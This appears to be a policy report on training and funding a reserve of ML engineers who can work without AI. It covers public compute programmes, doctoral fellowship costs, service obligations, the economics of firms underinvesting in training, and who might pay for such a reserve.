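Academics compete to publish papers rather than to ship products, but AI helps with both. In a 2025 survey by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, 92% of undergraduates said they used AI in some form. The survey didn't cover ML doctoral students, but people who study language models probably use them at least as much.

Public compute programmes also encourage researchers to use AI. The main US programme offers AI models as well as chips, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, wants to support experiments that AI systems run by themselves. This is a reasonable aim for a science agency, but a grant could pay for research without improving a student's ability to work without AI. For example, a student with 10,000 chip-hours and a coding agent could train fifty small models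 without diagnosing a single fault by hand.

Students need some compute, because many ML faults appear only once a model is training. A programme meant to supply a reserve of engineers and researchers who can work without AI would have to pay for teaching and testing as well as chips.

### What the United States pays for

NSF launched the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. NSF says it gives researchers access to computing, data and software from government agencies, universities and more than 25 private partners. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that about 900 research teams and educators used it in its first two and a half years.

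NSF has awarded $35 million over five years for a centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, to run NAIRR. The award covers coordination, user support and training, but not research or new machines, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*.

NAIRR still lacks secure funding. A House committee has approved a bill to establish it in law, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026). MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Renew Their Push to Codify NAIRR* reports that the bill would fund NAIRR through donations from federal agencies and companies, with no new appropriation. AI companies could therefore end up paying for the chips on which academics learn to check those companies' models.

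The largest new academic machine is Horizon, at the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC). By July 2026 it had 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips installed (TACC, *Opening The Future of Science*, 2026), and its first phase is due to open to researchers in autumn 2026 (TACC, *Horizon*). Horizon serves every science, so ML will get only part of its capacity.

At the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3, a job using all 4,000 of Horizon's chips would stop about every 13 hours. Students allowed to help run Horizon would therefore get practice dealing with hardware failures, which they couldn't get on a small machine.

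NSF is also starting a $100 million programme of regional computing hubs, beginning with ten, according to *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026).

The White House has asked Congress to reduce most of this spending. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) proposes $655 million for AI, down from $965 million in the agency's 2025 spending plan. NSF says it will move NAIRR beyond the pilot stage but doesn't say how much money that will take. It requests $81 million to continue building the facility that includes Horizon.

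White House requests are a poor guide to what Congress will provide, however. For 2026, the White House requested $3.9 billion for NSF and Congress appropriated $8.75 billion. For 2027, the White House requested just under $4 billion, plus $900 million for an Antarctic ship, and a House committee approved $7 billion in May, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026). That would still be a 20% cut from 2026.

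NSF's Graduate Research Fellowships, which support students in all the sciences, have been just as unpredictable. NSF planned 2,300 awards for 2025 and made 1,500. The White House then requested enough money for about 800 in 2026, but NSF made nearly 2,600, a record. It expects to make 1,500 in 2027 (Zhang, 2026, *NSF Graduate Research Fellowships Expected to Fall Next Year*). A reserve needs a steady intake, and a programme whose awards vary this much could lose most of a year's recruits.

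Many other doctoral students are paid from their supervisors' research grants, which the request would cut even more. NSF estimates that its money would reach 13,000 graduate students in 2027, compared with 40,200 under the 2025 plan.

### Britain, the European Union and India

Other governments have also promised much more computing than they have delivered. The figures below are mostly from 2025.

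| Programme | Promised | Approved or budgeted | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Research Resource | Twenty times the capacity by 2030 | £225 million for Isambard-AI, its largest machine | 5,448 chips at Isambard-AI, fully open since July 2025 |
| EU: AI Factories | €20 billion, partly private, for up to five much larger "gigafactories" | About €10 billion for supercomputers and AI Factories, 2021–2027 | 19 sites chosen by October 2025, some still without new machines |
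| India: IndiaAI Mission | ₹104 billion over five years | ₹20 billion for 2025–26 | About 38,000 chips available to rent |

India's government budgeted ₹5.5 billion for the first year of its IndiaAI Mission, then cut its spending estimate for that year to ₹1.7 billion. The government rents AI chips from private companies and subsidises users, who pay as little as ₹65 (less than a dollar) an hour. The plan also includes 500 doctoral fellowships.

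In August 2024 a new British government shelved £500 million that its predecessor had promised for the AI Research Resource. Five months later it announced the resource's twentyfold expansion. The EU's AI Factories are open to researchers, but their main purpose is to help start-ups and small companies.

Britain's centres for doctoral training are probably the best fit for a reserve. Each centre admits a group of students every year and teaches them together, so the whole group could take the same from-scratch course and unaided examination. In 2023 the government announced £117 million for 12 such centres in AI. US fellows can take their funding to almost any university, which makes a common course harder to arrange. None of these programmes appears to require students to show that they can work without AI.

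### What one doctoral graduate costs

An NSF fellowship pays the student $37,000 a year and the university $16,000 in place of tuition and fees, according to NSF. The fellowship lasts three years, so somebody else has to pay for the rest of the doctorate.

Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2 took eight chips for 24 hours, or 192 chip-hours. Ten runs of that size a year would let a student train small models from scratch, break them and try again. Over five years this comes to 9,600 chip-hours, which would cost $48,000 to $72,000 at the March 2026 price of a B200. At the higher price, the whole doctorate costs:

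| Item | Five-year cost |
|---|---:|
| Stipend | $185,000 |
| Tuition and fees | $80,000 |
| Compute | $72,000 |
| Total | $337,000 |

The real cost to a university may be higher, because many charge more than $16,000 and the table leaves out the supervisor's time. If a third of students leave without a degree, on average halfway through, the cost per graduate rises to about $421,000.

At the earlier figure of $250,000 a year for pay and overheads, a junior ML engineer costs as much in 16 months as the student does in five years. But the engineer also does useful work, and the net cost in the earlier example was $160,000 a year, including the preceptor. A one-year preceptorship therefore costs less than half as much as a doctorate. Four years at that rate would cost $640,000, though the engineer's net cost should fall with experience. The preceptorship is the better choice for a company that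 needs people who know its own systems, but a government that wants independent checkers gets more years of training for its money from the doctorate, and some research as well.

A British doctorate is cheaper. At the 2025–26 national rates, four years of stipend and fees come to about £103,000 before compute.

The example reserve of 200 people needs 25 newly qualified members a year. Training them all through US doctorates would cost about $10.5 million a year, or 4% of the $247 million that the White House requested for NSF's fellowships in 2027.

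These students need only a tiny share of the compute the US already has. If 150 students each used 1,920 chip-hours a year, they would use less than 1% of the annual capacity of Horizon's first 4,000 chips. A government that wants a reserve of people who can work without AI therefore has little reason to build another supercomputer to train them. It should guarantee these students a small share of an existing one and spend the rest of the money on teachers and examiners.

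### Conditions a funder could attach

A funder could require a period of public service, an unaided exam or a from-scratch training project. Of these, only public service is already a condition of a public AI scholarship in the United States. NSF's ordinary fellowships have "no service or payback requirement".

NSF's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Education Innovation and Scholarship for Service* already requires scholarship students to work in the AI or cybersecurity mission of a government organisation for at least as long as they held the scholarship. Those who don't must repay the money, less a share for any service they completed. Doctoral students are eligible. Students on the AI track take at least four AI courses and two in cybersecurity, and learn to protect AI systems, which overlaps with what a checker needs to know.

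NSF has announced the first awards since the programme added AI. The programme's future is uncertain because the 2027 budget request would cut funding for the scholarships to $22 million, from $72 million in the 2025 plan.

A graduate could serve as a public evaluator at a body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Serving as a teacher also has a precedent in NSF's Noyce scholarships for future school science and mathematics teachers. For each year of support, recipients must teach for two years in a school that has trouble recruiting. Nobody seems to have applied this to ML, though a reserve would need 30 to 50 preceptors and could use such graduates as assistants. In either job, the contract should specify hands-on work, because a graduate who spends five years writing policy papers will meet the obligation but lose much of the skill.

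An unaided ML examination is only an idea so far. Many US doctoral programmes already hold a qualifying examination in the first two or three years, so a funder could add a supervised day in which students trace planted faults without AI. Students should get two attempts. If passing requires finding six faults out of ten, a student who finds 60% of faults in the long run would have only a 63% chance of passing the first time, but a second attempt with new faults raises the chance to 87%. For a student who finds 30%, it rises only from 5% to 9%. The funder should also repeat the test near the end of the doctorate, because a pass in the second year is weak evidence of what a student can do unaided after three more years of using agents.

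Courses such as Stanford's have students train a model from scratch, but apparently no grant requires such a project. Supervisors have little reason to encourage one, because reproducing a known model rarely leads to a paper, so the funder would have to pay for the student's time. Six more months of support and ten training runs would cost about $41,000 per student. Universities could also accept the project as a thesis chapter, which would cost them nothing.

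Conditions like these work better on fellowships than on compute grants, because a university can test a fellow's skills but can hardly tell whether a student or an agent wrote the code that ran on a shared machine.

### Would the graduates arrive too late?

A student who starts a five-year doctorate in autumn 2027 will graduate in 2032. A simple METR model cited by IFP projects that AI will be doing more than 99% of AI research tasks by then, and leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028. If these forecasts are right, no new doctoral student will graduate before AI is doing nearly all AI research.

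A doctoral student who passes an examination without AI after two years could join a checking team in 2029, before graduating. That is sooner than anyone would qualify through a four-year training post, but still too late if the shortest forecasts are right.

Shorter doctorates would help a little. NSF is spending $47 million over five years on a pilot of four-year doctorates for more than 250 students across the sciences. Universities pay for the first year and NSF pays for the other three. Students do at least a year of their research at a company, which is expected to contribute at least $100,000 per student, according to Higher Ed Dive. The first group started in autumn 2026 and should finish in 2030.

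The company year could cancel out much of the benefit for a reserve, because a student placed with a leading AI developer would join a team that uses AI to write most of its code. The Department of Energy's planned $100 million fellowship, which the University of Washington lists among the announcements at a recent summit, may suit a reserve better. It would also fund four-year doctorates, but with one placement in industry and another at a national laboratory or research facility, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship Pilot Program Virtual Town Hall Registration*. Several of those laboratories run very large computers, where a student could learn to deal with failing hardware. The department has been asking universities how to design the programme, so there may still be time to propose a test that students take without AI.

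The quickest option is to pay doctoral students who are already close to finishing, many of whom learned to program before agents could do it for them. An extra year at NSF's rates, with ten training runs, would cost about $67,000 per student, or $1.7 million for 25 students. A government that takes the 2028 forecasts seriously should start with these students, and fund new doctorates only in case those forecasts are wrong.

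### Graduates who leave for industry

Most of the people trained this way will probably go to companies. NSF reports that among new US doctorate recipients in computing, engineering and the physical sciences who had a definite job, more than 65% were going into industry. Higher Ed Dive puts the share across all fields, excluding people who went on to postdoctoral study, at 40% in 2024, up from 19% in 2004. Pay explains a lot of this. Anthropic's residencies pay at an annual rate of at least $350,000, more than nine times an NSF stipend.

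Graduates who join AI companies keep their ability to work without AI, so their move does little harm to a national fallback. It does more harm to independent checking, because someone who works for an AI company can't credibly check its models for the public.

A service obligation delays the move. If every graduate served for five years and then left, a reserve of 200 would need 40 graduates a year (200 / 5), at a cost of about $17 million. But a company could buy a graduate out by repaying five years of stipend and fees. That would cost $265,000, less than a year's pay in one of those residencies. As with the opt-out fee in an apprentice quota, a rich company will often prefer to pay. A reserve should keep these repayments. Under the existing scholarship they go to the US Treasury, so the programme loses the graduate and gets nothing towards training another.

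Citizenship rules also limit who can apply. NSF's fellowships and service scholarships are open only to US citizens and permanent residents (the fellowships also admit US nationals), while more than half of recent US doctorates in computer science went to people on temporary visas. Part of the reason for the restriction is that government evaluators may need security clearances. Teaching doesn't require a clearance, so a funder could let foreign students meet their service obligation by teaching.

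Even graduates who stay in the country will lose some of their ability if their employers have them supervise agents all year. A government could treat them like military reservists, paying them to come back each year for a five-day week of drills and a test. At $2,000 a day, this would cost $10,000 per person, or $2 million a year for 200 people. Employers would have to agree to give them the time off, preferably in the original contract, because a company is least likely to spare its engineers when a model launch is close.

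## Why competing firms underinvest, and who could pay

Most ML engineers work for companies, so a reserve of engineers who can work without AI depends largely on what companies will spend. A company that trains an engineer to work this way pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. The engineer may leave for a competitor. Even if the engineer stays, most of the benefit may go to people outside the company, for instance if the engineer finds a fault in a model that the public relies on.

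### Who pays for a skill that workers can take with them

In 1962 the economist Gary Becker explained why competing firms underinvest in general training, which is training whose value a worker can take to any employer. If training raises an engineer's output by $100,000 a year and other companies can see this, they will offer up to $100,000 a year more to hire that engineer. The company that did the training must match the offer or lose the engineer, and it earns nothing back either way. Becker concluded that the cost would be "borne by trainees, not by firms", in a passage that Singh and colleagues quote. Trainees accept low pay while they learn and recover the money later.

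This could work for some ML training. In the earlier preceptorship example, the company would break even if the junior's pay and overheads came to $90,000 a year instead of $250,000. Doctoral students on NSF fellowships accept far less than that.

But trainees will pay for a skill only if later employers reward it. A graduate might well take a pay cut to learn to train large models. If every employer supplies agents, though, the same graduate has little reason to take a further cut to learn to train models without them. Becker's answer therefore works better for ML skill in general than for unaided ability.

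Trainees may also give in to temptation. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) models a junior researcher who can build skill only by working without AI. Resisting a quick result takes self-control, and the effort required grows with the square of the payoff given up. AI makes a better quick result available, so slow work becomes harder to stick with, even for someone who never uses AI. Some researchers in the model then drop a long project for a short one. Others acquire a skill they would not otherwise have acquired, because AI makes staying unskilled less attractive. The paper is purely theoretical, but it suggests that giving trainees separate machines without AI could help them more than advising them to use AI sparingly.

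Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke replied to Becker in 1999 that firms will pay for general training if wages are compressed, meaning that training raises a worker's output by more than it raises their pay. If training adds $100,000 a year to an engineer's output but the firm can keep the engineer for an extra $60,000 a year, the firm gains $40,000 a year, which would cover $120,000 of training over three years. Wages can be compressed because changing jobs is inconvenient, because firms use fixed salary bands, or because rivals can't tell who is skilled.

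That last reason may apply to the ability to work without AI, because no widely recognised test of it exists. A public certificate would help trainees prove the skill to employers, but it would also help rival firms identify whom to poach. This would shift some of the cost of training from employers to trainees, and companies would probably ask for a subsidy in return for accepting the certificate.

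### Junior training as a commons problem

Large software companies used to train juniors largely as a by-product of getting code written. Experienced engineers were scarce and expensive, so juniors wrote much of the code and seniors corrected it. When a junior left after two years, the company lost some of the training but kept the code. Now that AI agents can write that code, companies have to justify the cost of training separately. Remote work had already weakened the training, because juniors learn a lot from sitting beside seniors, who often prefer to work from home.

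Experienced engineers have therefore become something like a shared resource that every company uses and none has to replenish. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* similarly argues that AI's current benefits depend partly on experts who developed their judgement before AI let people skip that effort.

Programmers have already depleted one shared resource, the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, without meaning to. At its peak in 2014, it received more than 200,000 new questions a month. By July 2026, it received about 1,400, according to *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026). The decline began before chatbots and accelerated after ChatGPT. Each programmer who asks a chatbot saves time, but fewer people then write the public answers that chatbots learned from.

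A small example with invented numbers shows why sensible companies may all stop training. Two companies can each pay $10 million a year to train a team. The team brings its own company $7 million in benefits and the other company $5 million, because some of the engineers move. The payoffs, in millions of dollars, are:

| | B trains | B doesn't train |
|---|---|---|
| **A trains** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −3, B gets 5 |
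| **A doesn't train** | A gets 5, B gets −3 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

A and B are each $3 million better off not training, whatever the other does. So neither trains and both gain nothing, although each would gain $2 million if both trained.

A government could change this with a subsidy of more than $3 million for each team. Alternatively, it could charge each company a $4 million levy and refund it to those that train. A company that refuses to train while the other trains would then get $1 million ($5 million minus the levy), less than the $2 million it would get by training. If both train, the government refunds the whole levy and pays only for administration.

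Companies could instead require trainees to stay for several years. If that let A keep $11 million of the $12 million in benefits, A would profit from training even if B trained no one. But the trainees would lose bargaining power, and ideas would spread more slowly between companies. California refuses to enforce most noncompete agreements, and many people think this helped Silicon Valley overtake the Boston area. Since January 2026 the state has also banned most contracts that make workers repay an employer when they leave, except in state-approved apprenticeships. A California company that wanted to require ML trainees to stay would probably have to use that exception.

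### Which workers a company keeps in practice

The payoff table treats all engineers alike. The model by Singh and colleagues also asks which workers a company would choose to keep in practice. The company sets engagement, *h*, from 0 (leave everything to the AI) to 1 (involve the person as fully as possible, through hands-on work or detailed review). As before, *s* is the worker's skill, α is the AI's capability and π is the chance that the AI fails. Average output is

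(1 − π)[α + δh(s − α)] + πs

where δ is the influence a person's involvement has on the result. If the worker is worse than the AI, *s* − α is negative, so involving that person lowers output today. The company's reason to do it is the worker's skill in the next period, which is

s + (1 − π)[φhπ − γ(1 − h)](α − s)

Skill stays level when engagement *h* equals γ / (γ + φπ), where φ is the speed of learning, γ is the speed of forgetting and π is the AI's failure rate. Singh and colleagues use φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3 in two of their examples. With those values, a company must set engagement at 57% to preserve skill if the AI fails 45% of the time, at 86% if it fails 10% of the time, and at 98% if it fails 1% of the time.

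The requirement is so high because workers in the model learn only if the AI sometimes fails. The model includes nothing like planted faults or AI-off drills, which give people failures to practise on without making the real AI less reliable, so it overstates how much ordinary work people must do by hand to keep a skill.

If workers can't leave, the company wants only a fallback. It chooses a target skill and involves its least skilled workers most. They have the most room to improve, so each hour of involvement adds more skill. Pay also rises faster at higher skill levels, so improving a weak worker adds less to the wage bill than improving a strong one.

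The target skill can be low. In one example by Singh and colleagues, the AI's capability rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and the AI will fail 35% of the time in the second period. Their formula gives a target of about 0.25. If the AI will fail 30% of the time, the target falls to about 0.08, and at a 1% failure rate the company trains nobody. Greater AI capability doesn't change the target, because the worker's skill matters only when the AI is not working.

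Once workers can change employers, companies have another motive to build workers' skills. Singh and colleagues assume that companies pay the same for the same skill, so companies compete for workers by offering jobs that build skill. This favours people who are already nearly as good as the AI. If the AI's capability is 0.9, involving someone with a skill of 0.3 loses six times as much output as involving someone with a skill of 0.8 (0.6 against 0.1). The more skilled worker also gains more in future pay from a small improvement. Investment can therefore shift from the least skilled to the most skilled.

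Greater capability then increases engagement, because workers have more to learn. Greater reliability can also increase engagement when the AI fails very often, because fewer failures mean higher profits and more money to attract staff. When the AI rarely fails, greater reliability can reduce engagement by removing the failures people learn from. In one example, engagement peaks when the AI fails about half the time. Claude already succeeds in most of Anthropic's open-ended coding sessions, so further gains in reliability may well reduce practice there.

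*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) reaches a gloomier conclusion about capability than Singh and colleagues do. In its model, firms want workers to know less as AI becomes either more capable or more reliable. The conclusions differ mainly because competition for staff gives firms in Singh and colleagues' model a reason to teach. That reason is weak if workers care little about the skills a job builds, and mobility then reduces investment, as Becker expected.

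Singh and colleagues also construct a case in which one of two identical companies involves its workers fully, while the other doesn't involve them at all and later hires from the same pool. The free-rider earns 7.732 per worker, almost 4% more than the 7.465 earned by the company that trained them. Training survives because one company still earns more by training workers than by not training them, even when the other does none. The example assumes an AI that fails 72% of the time at first and 48% later, so it shows that this outcome is possible, not that it is likely in ML.

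The model is a better guide to which staff a company will favour than to how large a reserve a country needs. It has only two periods, so it can't show how skill and AI change together over many years, and AI progress in it doesn't depend on how much firms involve their workers. Its workers also don't affect one another's output, so it leaves out preceptors and the risk that the last person able to teach will leave. In the model, anyone at least as good as the AI keeps their skill without practice, which the Polish colonoscopy results give some reason to doubt. The model also doesn't include any separate public benefit from independent checking.

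### The augmentation trap

Competition between companies isn't the only reason for underinvestment, because a manager's interests can differ from those of the staff. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model one worker with skill *S* who uses AI for a share *u* of the work. Output is

(1 − u)S + (a + bS − cu)u

Here *a* is what the AI adds regardless of who uses it, *b* is how much the AI's value depends on the user's skill, and *c* reflects people's tendency to delegate the easiest tasks first. In the long run, skill settles at the worker's full potential multiplied by 1 − *u*, so someone who uses AI for half the work ends up with half the skill they could have had.

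If potential, *a*, *b* and *c* all equal 1 and skill adjusts at a rate of 0.3 a year, a manager who expects to stay about three years would choose to use AI for 26% of the work. Output jumps by 19% at first, then falls as skill fades. It drops below its old level after about four and a half years, by which time the manager has left, and settles 7% below it. A worker planning a ten-year career would choose 12.5%, and output would settle less than 2% below the old level.

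Caosun and Aral define an augmentation trap as a case where someone else's choice of AI policy leaves a worker worse off over a career than if AI had never arrived. The three-year manager's choice narrowly meets this definition, since the worker's discounted output is 9.97, compared with 10 without AI. Workers who choose freely never fall into the trap, because they can always refuse AI. This is a reason to let engineers decide some of their own AI use, and to judge managers partly on how well their staff do on tests without AI after the manager has left.

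In the model, beginners fare worse if the AI performs well regardless of who uses it. Small differences in skill can then grow, because weaker workers delegate more, so they learn less and delegate even more. In one example, people whose skill starts below about a third of their potential lose all of it, while those who start above that point reach their full potential. An AI-free period at the start of a career could get a junior past such a threshold, though nobody has measured whether real engineers have one or where it lies.

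Catrinescu extends the model to a firm with juniors and seniors. The firm saves money immediately, but loses no output until 2032 and only 1.5% by 2035. Its capacity to do work that AI can't handle falls by 41% by 2035. These dates depend on an assumed pace of adoption and a guess about how fast AI suppliers absorb expert knowledge, so they aren't reliable forecasts. The order of events is more believable, and it explains why a finance department could see no problem in several years of accounts.

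Catrinescu also estimates that, in an example team, workers had paid 93% of the cost of building the expertise that AI now replaces. This is roughly what Becker would expect. A company that never paid for its engineers' skill may also fail to notice that it is using that skill up.

### Employers that count AI use

Some employers discourage work without AI. Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told staff that embracing AI was "a baseline expectation". *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Amazon employees set agents to work on pointless tasks to climb an unofficial leaderboard of AI use, which the company scrapped in May 2026.

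In October, Terk Terkowitz, a vice president and senior engineer at Amazon, told engineers that not every task needs AI. Terkowitz said that if AI didn't help with their work, this was "a finding, not a failing", and asked them to document the reason and tell their manager. Terkowitz also called token counts a "deeply flawed" measure of productivity.

Yet Terkowitz wrote that such measures still correlate well with useful output, and encouraged managers to look at team members near the 10th and 90th percentiles of AI use. In *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*, Neely (2026) notes that the memo also warns that people who don't adopt AI are falling behind. Engineers may reasonably wonder which of these messages will affect their careers.

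The memo does little to help a reserve, because it excuses engineers whose work AI can't help with, whereas unassisted practice means doing work that AI could do faster. An engineer who works without AI one day a week will use perhaps 20% less AI than a colleague. Someone on a three-month rotation will use none and will almost certainly be in the bottom tenth by usage. A company with a reserve should therefore remove practice time from its usage figures before managers see them.

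Amazon is still hiring junior staff, 11,000 including interns, according to Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*. But if their managers watch for low AI use, these recruits have a reason to use an AI agent from their first week.

Cost may moderate AI use more than concern about skill does. Osmonbekov cites a report that an unnamed company accidentally spent $500 million on Claude in a month because it had not limited its employees' use.

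### What AI companies could do together

If competition stops companies from training their engineers and researchers to work without AI, they could agree to do it together. They face a similar problem over slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition for an international way to pace development, and that signatories say no laboratory can slow down alone.

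A reserve is a much smaller sacrifice, about 1.5% of output if a tenth of the engineers belong to it. A leading laboratory could give that up without waiting for its rivals, so competitive pressure is a weaker excuse for not keeping a reserve than for not slowing down.

Joint action also carries legal risk. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

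If companies cooperate to maintain a reserve of people who can work without AI, the agreement with the greatest legal risk would be a promise not to hire each other's trainees. That would directly prevent poaching, but the US Justice Department sued Google, Apple and four other companies in 2010 over similar promises. A shared test or a common library of planted faults would be much safer, because neither limits pay, hiring or output. Companies should still get legal advice before they agree on how many people each will train or how much time each will schedule for work without AI.

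A government standard would avoid some of this risk. Under the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

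Those standards could include a staffing rule. For example, each safety team might need ten people who had passed a supervised test without AI in the past year, and the auditor would check the results. About ten people could check one company's evaluations, so the rule would create 60 checkers in all. If each earned $500,000 and practised one day a week, the lost output would cost each company about $750,000 a year.

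However, the accord is voluntary, and the published deadlines concern teams, auditors and controls rather than skills. The checkers would also work for the companies they check. Such a staffing rule would establish a test cheaply, but it would not replace evaluators who work for the public.

### What a reserve of 200 would cost

The example reserve has 200 qualified members, 30 to 50 of whom serve as preceptors, and about 150 trainees. The table assumes one preceptor for every four trainees, or 37.5 preceptors, with each preceptor teaching 40% of the time. Members practise working without AI one day a week, which reduces their output by 15% if AI makes them four times as productive. All output is valued at what the company pays for it.

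The first column uses a salary of $500,000 a year for an experienced engineer, the top of the range for Anthropic's residencies. The second uses $173,000, the advertised pay for senior US developers in early 2026. The least certain assumption is that each trainee's cost exceeds the value of their work by a fifth of a senior salary, which matches the earlier example of a $100,000 shortfall.

| Annual cost | At $500,000 | At $173,000 |
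|---|---:|---:|
| Trainees' shortfall (150 × 20% of senior pay) | $15.0m | $5.2m |
| Preceptors' teaching time (37.5 × 40%) | $7.5m | $2.6m |
| Members' unaided day (200 × 15%) | $15.0m | $5.2m |
| Drills and tests (three full-time organisers, plus chips) | $1.6m | $0.7m |
| Chips for practice (350 people × 1,920 hours × $7.50) | $5.0m | $5.0m |
| Written records for 20 systems | $1.0m | $0.3m |
| **Total** | **about $45m** | **about $19m** |

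Drills take place on the members' unaided days, so the table counts that time only once. The figures leave out most overheads, which might add a quarter to the staff costs and bring the first total to about $55 million. A 10% bonus for members who pass their tests would add another $10 million at the higher pay.

Even so, the $500 million AI bill that the unnamed company accidentally ran up in one month would fund the reserve for about 11 years at the higher pay. If four companies each hosted a team of 50, each would pay about $11 million a year. Because the total is small, disagreement over who pays and doubt about whether the reserve is useful are probably bigger obstacles.

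Training new members is expensive, though. At the higher pay, trainees and preceptors cost $22.5 million a year and produce 25 qualified people. That is $900,000 per qualified person, compared with about $421,000 per graduate for a US doctorate, largely because half of all trainees drop out. If only a quarter dropped out, the figure would fall to about $700,000, so choosing trainees carefully could save several million dollars a year.

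### Matching costs to payers

The broadest case for public money comes from Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that AI makes work cheap to produce but not to verify. In their model, checking a task costs more when the checker is paid more or the results take longer to appear, and less when the checker has more expertise. People gain that expertise through routine work, which AI takes over first. A company that stops training beginners therefore makes checking more expensive later, for itself and for everyone else.

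Catalini and colleagues want governments to pay for "flight simulators for work" that would maintain a "strategic human capital reserve" of experts who could audit machines in a crisis. These experts would keep their skills by practising on simulated emergencies. The proposal is very close to a reserve that trains on planted faults and drills without AI. Governments already subsidise training in aviation, medicine and defence.

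The proposal takes up only a few sentences of a long theoretical paper and gives no size, budget or test. Catalini and colleagues also think preserving skills is not enough, and they put more emphasis on AI tools that help people check faster. Those tools may improve everyday checking, but someone who can check only with AI's help is of little use when the AI itself is suspect. A government that adopted the proposal would have to specify that some members must work without AI.

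Public money need not cover everything, since several of the costs have a more natural payer:

| Cost | Likely payer | Payer's motive |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees and preceptors | Training levy, or a tax credit | To stop some companies living off others' training |
| Unaided days for a fallback | The company | To recover faster from its own failures |
| Unaided days for a continuation team | Defence ministry | To keep working if a supplier is cut off or compromised |
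| Drills and tests | The company, perhaps at an insurer's request | To show that the fallback works |
| Chips for practice | Science agencies | To train researchers on machines they already fund |
| Written records | The company | To lose less when an engineer leaves |
| Trials and start-up costs | Philanthropy | To get public evidence that companies would keep to themselves |

**A training levy** is well suited to covering costs that companies avoid because of free-riding. At the British rate of 0.5% of pay, companies with a combined pay bill of $4.5 billion (9,000 employees at $500,000 each) would raise the whole $22.5 million for trainees and preceptors.

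Britain's experience shows how such a levy can miss beginners. Since April 2017, employers with an annual pay bill above £3 million have paid 0.5% of it, less an allowance, and those in England can spend the money on apprenticeships. Starts in England nevertheless fell from about 495,000 in 2016–17 to 376,000 a year later, and to about 340,000 in 2023–24. Higher-level starts more than tripled over the whole period, as many employers used the money to train existing staff. In January 2026 the government stopped paying for most new master's-level apprenticeships for people aged 22 and over.

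Other reforms took effect at the same time, so the levy doesn't explain the whole fall. But an employer that must spend the money or lose it will often choose training it already wanted. A levy for ML should refund only the cost of training people with less than two years' technical experience, and only if they take a test without AI. The British levy pays for training and assessment but not wages. An ML levy should also cover wages and teaching time, because nearly all the cost in the ML example is people's time.

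**A tax credit** needs no new fund, and the government could pay it only when a trainee passes, so companies would bear the risk of bad training. But covering the full cost would take up to $900,000 for each trainee who passes, which would be hard to defend to voters. The government would also have to pay the credit in cash to companies without taxable profits, or the credit wouldn't reach some of the start-ups that hire the fewest juniors.

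Companies have the clearest motive to pay for their own fallback, records and drills, because they bear most of the loss when a system stops. They shouldn't control the budget of the people who check their models, since they could cut it after an unwelcome finding. The public evaluator or science agency that employs those checkers should pay for their practice working without AI.

**Science agencies** could supply the chips, since all 350 members and trainees together would use less than 2% of Horizon's annual capacity. But agencies would be a poor source of money for a company's own staff, because that would subsidise some of the world's richest employers.

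**A defence ministry** is the most likely funder of a continuation team. The Pentagon has experience of losing a supplier from its ban on Anthropic's products, and the programme that keeps US nuclear weapons designers in practice has received more in a year than this whole reserve would cost. But defence officials would probably want people with security clearances and keep the results secret, so a ministry would be a poor funder for checkers whose findings should reassure the public.

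**Philanthropy** is better suited to one-off costs than to salaries that continue for decades. For example, the year-long trial of practice schedules described earlier would cost about $7 million in lost output, assuming the higher pay. A foundation could compensate the companies on condition that they publish the results, which would help later programmes decide how much practice to fund.

**Insurers** could give a discount to companies that pass surprise drills. Catalini and colleagues propose requiring companies with highly autonomous agents to carry liability insurance or hold capital against possible harm, which would give insurers more influence. A discount for outages alone would be modest. If a company has a 1% chance each year of losing $1 billion in a long outage, and a reserve team would halve the loss, the insurer would save an average of $5 million a year, less than half the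 cost of a 50-person team.

Insurers also need figures on how often such failures happen and how much a reserve reduces the damage, but nobody has these figures yet. Catalini and colleagues want regulators to require standard incident reports first. They add that private insurers may be unable to cover the systemic harm from the most advanced systems. A continuation team would prepare for much the same events, so the government would probably have to pay for the team.
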